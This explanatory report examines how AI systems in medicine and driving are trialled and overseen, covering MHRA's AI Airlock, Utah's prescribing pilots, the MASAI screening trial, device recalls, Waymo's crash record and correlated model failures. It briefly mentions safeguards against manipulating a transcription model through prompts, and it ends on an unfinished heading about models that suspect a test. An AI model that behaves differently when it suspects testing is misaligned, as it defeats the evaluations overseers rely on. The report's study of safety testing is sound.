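The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has run a sandbox called the AI Airlock since April 2024. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, during which the programme chose seven products from 51 applications. Four were "simulation only", which here meant that experts discussed the product in workshops. The other three were tested in more than one environment.

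One of those three was TORTUS, which turns speech in medical consultations into written notes. Its developers tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run under real-world conditions. The first safeguard, which finds and removes invented content, worked well in both. The second, which blocks attempts to manipulate the product through its prompts, greatly reduced out-of-scope behaviour in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in the shadow run, because real users were not trying to manipulate the product.

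The MHRA's expert committee concluded that manufacturers who rely on artificial tests risk preparing for conditions that rarely occur and missing the variation that does occur. That is a fair lesson about routine use, but artificial tests are still needed because a short trial without attackers can't show how the product would respond to an attack.

Elsewhere, MHRA reports that about 39% of real-world notes contained material beyond what the product was meant to produce when guardrails were not active, and 20% did when they were. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier result unless the 20% reflects the combined effect of several safeguards.

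Human checking may also weaken as people come to trust a product. TORTUS scored 0.989 out of 1 for precision in real use, and workshop participants in the programme expected such consistent results to lead doctors to read the notes less carefully. They suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each review and how much they edit. Both measures are indirect, because doctors may also edit less when the notes have improved. Planting a few known errors would be a more direct test, provided someone removes them before they reach a patient's record.

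An independent evaluation found that participants were satisfied with the programme but wanted MHRA to turn its findings into clearer guidance. The Airlock mainly tested regulation. None of its 14 stated objectives was to measure whether patients fared better, so its results can't show whether they did.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has let AI systems issue prescriptions to real patients. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI diagnoses acne and prescribes a first treatment without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot is open only to adults, excludes severe acne and offers no oral medicines. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from treatments approved in advance.

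Physicians' checks become lighter in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews the system's decisions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample of prescriptions every week |

In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may already have the medicine when the physician notices a problem. In the third, nobody may ever review a given patient's prescription. A day's delay in correcting an acne cream prescription will rarely cause serious harm, which makes this schedule easier to defend. It would be much harder to justify for a heart drug. Whether 100 or 500 patients are enough to justify each step is a statistical question.

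Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases. But a high overall score can again hide failures in rare cases. If 97 of 100 patients had acne and three had a condition that looks like it, a system that recommended the same cream to everyone could still agree with a good physician 97% of the time. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may also accept it too readily. A better test would have them decide before seeing it, and would report the results for unusual cases separately.

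The state revised a similar schedule in its earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Originally, the pilot could leave its first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal, after 250 prescriptions in total. That averages 1.3 per drug, so the AI could have started renewing prescriptions for some drugs on its own before a physician had reviewed any of its renewals for them. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions within each group of medications, and has removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

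After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team had found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

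This record is reassuring about the pilot but is much weaker evidence about the AI working alone, since a physician was still approving every renewal. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, worried that the AI would renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. The state declined the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* that physicians were reviewing every decision. That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not settle whether the later phases would be safe.

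The legal position is also uncertain. Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

### The MASAI trial

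An agreement rate cannot show whether patients do better with an AI system than without it. Finding out requires comparing them with similar patients whose care does not use the system, and random assignment is the most reliable way to make the groups similar.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray. The AI gave each X-ray a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results.

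The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others grew after the screening. This rate is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because a system could raise that number by finding growths that would never have caused harm.

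There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 cases compared with 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval was narrowly below 1.20, so AI screening counted as no worse under the 20% margin set before the trial.

The result does not prove that AI reduced interval cancers, because the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. Yet Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports that the AI screening "achieved" a 12% reduction. ICT&health's headline, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), also goes beyond the evidence. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues present those counts only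 as a description.

The evidence on detection is firmer. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. ICT&health cites earlier results from the trial, in which AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. A health service could therefore reasonably adopt the system even if interval cancers did not fall.

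Anyone who uses a "no worse than now" rule has to decide how much worse would still be acceptable, because no trial can show that two methods are exactly equal. In MASAI, the 20% margin was set before the results were known, and anyone can challenge it. A 20% increase on 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened would be about 35 more per 100,000.

The trial was also slow. Its main results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to emerge. A supplier could release several new versions of its software in that time. The findings apply most directly to the system and working arrangements that the trial used in Sweden. They may not hold everywhere, as the sepsis model's failures at new hospitals suggest.

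### Recalls and clinical validation

MASAI is only indirect evidence that trials prevent harm, because it compared women screened with and without AI, rather than AI products that had and had not been through a trial.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI medical devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall records. Nearly all such devices reach the US market through a route that does not require prospective testing on people. Sixty of the 950 (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices that used the same route.

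The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, 2.8 times the odds would mean that about 10% of devices without it were recalled.

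This association does not show that validation prevented recalls, because companies chose whether to validate their devices. A company in a hurry might skip validation and also write poor instructions, test its software badly and ignore early complaints. Its devices would then have more recalls even if validation made no difference. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, but could not adjust for how careful each company was.

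Recall counts also partly reflect how widely a device is used, because somebody is more likely to notice a fault and act on it when thousands of hospitals use the device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but wider sales could explain part of the gap. The validation data are also imperfect because they come from public summaries, which may omit studies that a company has done. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

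A lack of validation could still plausibly have caused some of the recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the 182 recalls, and a test on real patients' data could have caught some of those errors. Validation would have done less to prevent the 14 recalls for physical hazards. A regulator could test the link properly by requiring validation for different types of device from randomly chosen dates, then comparing their recalls and injuries.

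The timing of the recalls may be more useful for planning a rollout. If many faults are found in the first year, a limited release during that year would expose fewer patients to them. Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators could issue temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. However, a limited release also gives users fewer chances to notice faults, so the company would have to actively look for them.

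### Deciding when to stop

A trial needs a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which it pauses or ends. A rule for moving to the next stage is not enough, because a pilot that misses its target for advancing may continue at its current stage even if it is already harming people.

Utah's published rules are clearer about when a pilot can advance than about when it should stop. Companies can propose safety benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. The state can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but the rules don't specify for patients or doctors what would lead it to do so. A written rule for stopping would be harder to relax when a popular project runs into trouble.

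The choice of measure matters as much as who sets the limit. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* describes another Utah pilot, for psychiatric medicines, in which physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals before the AI can proceed. That allows up to four disagreements, which would hardly matter if they concerned the length of a renewal, but a single renewal for a patient in a dangerous state could be fatal. The rule should therefore limit severity as well as the percentage of disagreements. The MHRA reached a similar view in the Airlock, where participants favoured combining the frequency of errors with their severity.

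Agreement rates also depend on which cases the AI decides itself. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests, 50 of which are difficult, and it gets 20 of those wrong. If it handles all 1,000, physicians will agree with 98% of its decisions. If it refers the 50 difficult cases to a physician, physicians will agree with every decision it makes. Referring them does make the system safer, but an update could undo this by making the AI refer fewer cases. Utah has invited its medical board to review both agreement rates and the number of cases referred, which would help reveal such a change.

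Reports of failures also have to reach the people who can stop the trial. In Utah, each company sends the state a monthly report, and the state audits the key figures. But the companies employ the physicians who take responsibility for the prescriptions, and Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the team overseeing its pilot. These physicians have a reason to be careful because their licences are at risk, but they also have an interest in the project's success. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to share data with outside auditors the state approves. Those auditors could ask independent dermatologists to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer.

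Patients may not report failures. Someone whose acne does not improve might stop using the app, and someone with a misdiagnosed condition might see another doctor who never contacts the company. A pilot that relies on complaints will miss both cases. Contacting every patient a few weeks after treatment would catch more failures and is manageable with 500 patients.

For industrial plants, CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which operators return to systems without AI. The utility could require a return to alarm-only mode if its detector misses one fallen line or cuts off more than two sound lines in a month. The control-room supervisor should be able to make that change immediately, without asking the manager responsible for the project's budget. The utility would also have to keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand, since nobody will want to switch off the detector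 if no one can take over.

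## How much testing is enough

Utah's acne pilot relaxes its physicians' checks after 100 patients and again after 500. Whether those numbers are large enough depends on how rare a failure the state wants to rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system fails in a fraction p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. It has a chance of 1 − p of getting through one case without failing, and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n cases. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, analysts usually set that chance at 5%:

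(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system handles n independent cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a higher failure rate would get through n cases without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, since that probability also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

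If a system is tested on 100 patients without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3%, or 3 divided by the number of patients. After 500 patients without a failure, the limit is about 0.6%. A system that fails one patient in 200 would still have an 8% chance of showing no failures in all 500. A single failure among the 500 raises the limit to about 0.95%, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.

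The same arithmetic shows that a small pilot is likely to miss rare faults. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in a pilot of 500 (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). If the system then treats a million patients, that fault will cause about 100 failures. A pilot would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once, and someone would still have to recognise it.

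A team can therefore work backwards from the planned rollout. If a health service expects a million cases and would accept at most ten serious errors, it can tolerate a rate of one in 100,000. Showing by testing alone that the system meets this rate would take about 300,000 cases without a serious error.

### Matching a human driver

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to go about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

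That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars do sometimes kill people but are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at the same level of confidence. That would take about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles.

More common harms are much easier to study. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate. The human death rate also changes over time. It has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matches today's drivers may not match those of ten years from now.

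### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a far stricter limit of about one failure likely to destroy an airliner per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without such a failure.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot establish rates this low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

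Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to estimate how long testing would take if developers repaired each bug they found and extrapolated the improvement. To reach the target, the last bug testers would need to find would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repair improve reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair usually removes a less important fault than the one before. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. A repair can also introduce a fault that is worse than the old one.

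They also give a simple guide for someone with no other evidence. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

Systems that act rarely and that developers can test quickly are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month could reach the target in about 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A model that reads X-rays can also work through an archive much faster than a clinic produces new images, although the hospital must know the right answer for each archived image.

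In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stress that they never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. When the evidence cannot show that a system meets its target, people can deploy it with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or accept a less strict target at first. Littlewood and Strigini regard the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

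### Waymo's record

Driverless cars have now covered roughly the distance in RAND's best case. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes than expected |
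|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

The figures in the top row imply about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, but even nine would be roughly 85% below the human figure. Because the improvement is so large, Waymo needed far fewer miles to demonstrate it than a car only slightly better than human drivers would have.

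The comparison depends on how Waymo calculates the human rate. It uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

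A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. The rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because the cars drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. A human driver would have about two crashes over that distance, based on the overall human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles given by Smart Cities Dive.

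A robotaxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside to hurt, which makes the injury figures harder to interpret. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of a sample of 167 crashes from several driverless fleets caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among the 80 driverless crashes with a passenger on board, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity. Empty cars benefit public safety, but they are not evidence of better driving. They cannot explain all of Waymo's result, however, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

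The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate, but it does not settle whether they cause fewer deaths. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer. That rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying that it has not driven far enough.

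The data also cannot show how the cars would perform in snow or on freeways. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still fall short of the "careful and competent" driver in British law. Waymo also says that the crash comparison does not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement in its safety case before each release. Evidence from 271 million miles could not have been available before the first driverless taxi carried a passenger.

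### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose a utility's detector catches all 3,000 faults that occur during 30 storms. The rule gives a failure rate below 0.1%. But if the detector's performance depends on the type of storm, so that it catches either every fault in a storm or none, the utility has effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 10%.

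*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor doubts that a car's successive miles are independent, seeing some failures can, counterintuitively, allow confidence in the car's safety to approach certainty. A likely reason is that a long run without failures may mean only that successes come in clusters, whereas a few scattered failures give more information about how the outcomes are correlated.

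The calculation also assumes the system stays the same. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, and most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Dividing the record by version would leave much less evidence about each. For general-purpose AI, Wisakanto and colleagues argue that standard calculations of the time between failures are insufficient, because fine-tuning and new releases keep changing how the system makes decisions.

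Finally, a system has to be tested in conditions similar to those in which it will be used. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into a prediction for another. The failures of Epic's first sepsis model at new hospitals are a recent example of this problem. Even if a system treats all five hundred patients at one clinic correctly, that may be weak evidence of how well it will treat patients elsewhere.

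### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Assessors can reduce the amount of testing needed by using what engineers already know. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as test results arrive. When failures are very rare, however, the estimate depends heavily on the starting belief, and few people can justify a detailed one.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver". The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement. Here, it assigns the remaining 10% probability to the car being very slightly worse than a human driver, which is the hardest kind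 of unsafe car to detect.

The assessor begins with 90% confidence that the car is safe, or odds of 9 to 1, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95%. A car 100 times as safe as a human driver would complete 69 million miles without a death about 99% of the time, compared with about 47% for a car at the human rate. A clean record over that distance is about 2.1 times as likely with the safer car, which raises the odds to about 19 to 1. The fleet therefore needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence would need 476 million.

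The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the justification could come from simple safety equipment, such as a separate system that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods. A company's past successes provide limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no other evidence should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier products, all similar to the new one and known to have met the same extreme target.

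A single death during testing can also undo much of the reduction in the test miles required. After one death, supporting a claim that a car is about 2.6 times as safe as human drivers takes 3.9 billion miles under this method, three to four times as many as under standard Bayesian calculations.

Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to updates and new cities. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version's 69 million. It needs more because the assessor no longer has a strong independent reason to believe it is safe.

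### Concentrating on rare situations

Most ordinary miles are uneventful, so developers can learn more by testing dangerous situations directly. The calculation has two parts:

Failures per mile from a situation = how often it occurs per mile × chance of failure when it occurs

Suppose a pedestrian is thrown into a car's path once every 10 million miles. Developers simulate 3,000 variations and the car handles every one. By the rule of three, it fails in fewer than one such case in 1,000, so this situation should cause fewer than one failure in 10 billion miles. Showing this by ordinary driving would take 30 billion miles.

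This method works only if the estimate of how often the situation occurs is right and the 3,000 variations are realistic. It also covers only situations somebody has thought of. Waymo reports that in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had all of those crashes, so replaying them would not reveal mistakes that people seldom make, such as driving on with a pedestrian under the car.

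Some simulators surround the car with realistic traffic to reveal unforeseen problems. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 such tests of the route-planning software in Autoware Universe, a driving system. The tests produced about four crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate used in the study. A rate that high is easy to measure. However, the software received perfect information about surrounding objects, so the tests could not expose errors caused by a hidden pedestrian or a faulty sensor.

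Faster computers have made long simulated tests more practical since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is accurate and can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a million simulated miles are little use as evidence of safety if the simulator records dangerous manoeuvres as successes.

### Near misses

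Near misses, such as braking hard to avoid a cyclist, happen much more often than injuries, so a team can measure their rate within weeks. But to estimate the injury rate from them, the team has to know how many near misses occur per injury, and that ratio may differ between human and automated drivers.

The ratio of injury crashes to serious crashes can differ widely between human drivers and an automated system. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every one that causes a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars have had about 60, although that figure is uncertain because it rests on only three serious crashes. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones. This error makes the cars look more dangerous than they are, but the same method could make another system look safer than it is.

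Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software, have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a downward trend in disengagements can help a company plan its testing but is not a sound basis for a safety claim. Drivers might intervene less because the software has improved, or because they have come to trust it too much.

Near misses are more useful as warnings than as evidence of safety. If hard braking near cyclists doubles after an update to a self-driving car, the company has good reason to stop and investigate before anyone is hurt. If it halves, the company still needs to check whether the car is avoiding danger earlier or failing to detect the cyclists.

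## Does testing at small scale prevent systemic failure?

Trials mostly measure how often one system fails. A systemic failure affects many parts of a sector at once, or spreads from one part to others, so its likelihood also depends on what those parts share. A utility with one faulty detector can borrow repair crews from its neighbours, but not if every utility in the region has the same fault on the same night.

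### How failures become systemic

A common-cause failure, in which units share a flaw or a condition, can stop a whole fleet at once. Gioino (2026) reports in *Fortune* that more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), the police blamed a "system failure", which suggests a common cause but doesn't identify it.

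In a cascade, one failure leads to the next. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because AI helps run the grid and AI data centres need the grid's power. A blackout could therefore disable the software that a utility needs to restore power.

A shared fallback can also become overloaded. A control room can take over from one detector, but not from 500 in the same minute, even if every detector hands over as designed.

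### The beta factor

Engineers often estimate common-cause failures with a beta factor (β), the fraction of a unit's failures that it shares with the other units. If each of two units fails with probability q, then:

Chance that both fail ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The term βq covers shared failures, and the squared term covers separate failures that coincide. Suppose each unit fails with probability 0.001 per demand. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in a million demands. If they share a tenth of their failures, both fail about once in 10,000 demands (0.0001 + 0.0009²), which is about 100 times as often.

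Adding a third unit of the same kind would barely change this result, because a shared failure disables all three. Reducing β from 10% to 1% would lower the chance that two units both fail to about 1 in 91,000. Making backups more different from each other therefore often reduces risk more than adding another one.

Engineers estimate β for hardware from operating experience and from checklists that cover, for example, whether the units share a power supply or a maintenance crew. β is close to 1 for two copies of the same AI model reading the same signal. Estimating it for two different models requires measuring how often they fail together.

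### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company, architecture and size.

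These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not beta factors. A backup's value depends on how often both models are wrong on the same case.

Research on software comes closer to answering that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs people wrote independently from the same specification also tended to fail on the same inputs.

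*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that some of this overlap may arise because certain cases are hard for every model. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and two models each fail 1% of the easy cases and 19% of the hard ones. Each model then fails 10% of cases overall, so an analyst who ignored difficulty would expect both to fail on 1%. They would actually both fail on about 1.8%, even if only case difficulty linked their failures.

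That matters for explaining why models are alike, but it is less reassuring to a utility. A fallen line in an ice storm stays live whether the two detectors missed it because they had the same training data or because ice is hard to detect. The utility also can't get the β for two power-line detectors from measurements on exam questions and programming problems. It would have to test both detectors on the same difficult recordings.

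Small overlaps can add up across a sector. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Similarly, a second opinion would be little help to a patient with unusual symptoms if every hospital's model missed the same disease.

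### The argument for testing first

The case for testing at small scale before a wide rollout can be set out as four premises:

1. Small trials reveal hazards that desk analysis misses.
2. A trial resembles full use closely enough for its results to carry over.
3. Any harm in the trial stays contained.
4. People act on the findings before they come to depend on the system.

If all four conditions hold, testing first makes systemic failure less likely. Moderate weaknesses in several of them can undo much of the benefit. If a trial has an 80% chance of triggering a dangerous fault, the staff have an 80% chance of recognising it, and the developer has an 80% chance of fixing it before rollout, the trial prevents the failure only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

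### Premise 1: trials reveal hazards that analysts miss

Good evidence supports this premise. For example, the sepsis model performed poorly at new hospitals, and the TORTUS safeguard had no significant effect in its shadow run. Even when analysts have thought of a hazard, they often need a trial to find out how large it is.

One objection is that small trials usually miss rare faults. This problem is worse for systemic failures, because adding more sites does not necessarily help. Suppose a citywide blackout happens once every five years on average. A six-month trial has about a 10% chance of including one, whether it covers ten cars or 1,000 in that city, because the extra cars all drive during the same six months.

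Testers can create rare conditions in a simulator or on a test rig instead of waiting for them to occur in a trial. But analysts must first think of those conditions, so this kind of testing depends on the desk analysis it is meant to improve on. Trials are better at revealing unforeseen problems that occur often.

### Premise 2: the trial resembles full use

Some failures occur only at scale. The research organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales uses the term "structural risks" for risks that come from wide-scale or high-impact deployment and have diffuse causes. In one well-documented example, a fleet of cars failed during a power cut in San Francisco in a way that the individual cars had not.

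On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual volume and answers took longer, leaving some cars stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

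The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, although ordinary traffic and the wider congestion caused some. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both wrote that more than 1,500 cars had stalled, but that figure counts stops, and The Voice of San Francisco explains that some cars stopped more than once.

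*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that a stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo wrote in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, but firefighters had already found one blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 pm. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and it lists delays but no injuries.

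The trouble came partly from the confirmation checks. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced them as a precaution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages, and even on that day the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. An analyst who looked at one car at a time would have had good reason to approve the checks.

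A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a safeguard can fail. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, or about seven requests a minute, and the assistants can answer 20 a minute. If a small outage makes 20 of the cars ask every five minutes, demand rises to about 11 requests a minute, which the team can handle. If a citywide outage makes all 800 ask that often, demand rises to 160 a minute. The queue then grows until so many cars are waiting that few are left to send new requests.

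The size of the outage matters as well as the size of the fleet. A pilot with 20 cars and one assistant might also become overloaded in a citywide blackout, but 20 stopped cars would do far less to block a city. Larger fleets can create new problems. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that this is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

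Defenders of small trials can reasonably argue that this failure was foreseeable. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, and Waymo could have sent its assistants several hundred simulated requests at once without putting more cars on the road. But then a trial has to reproduce the load that full use would place on shared staff, phone lines and roads, as well as the tasks that each unit performs.

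Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Those measures address this failure directly, but they would not necessarily help in an earthquake that also cut off communications.

### Models that suspect a test

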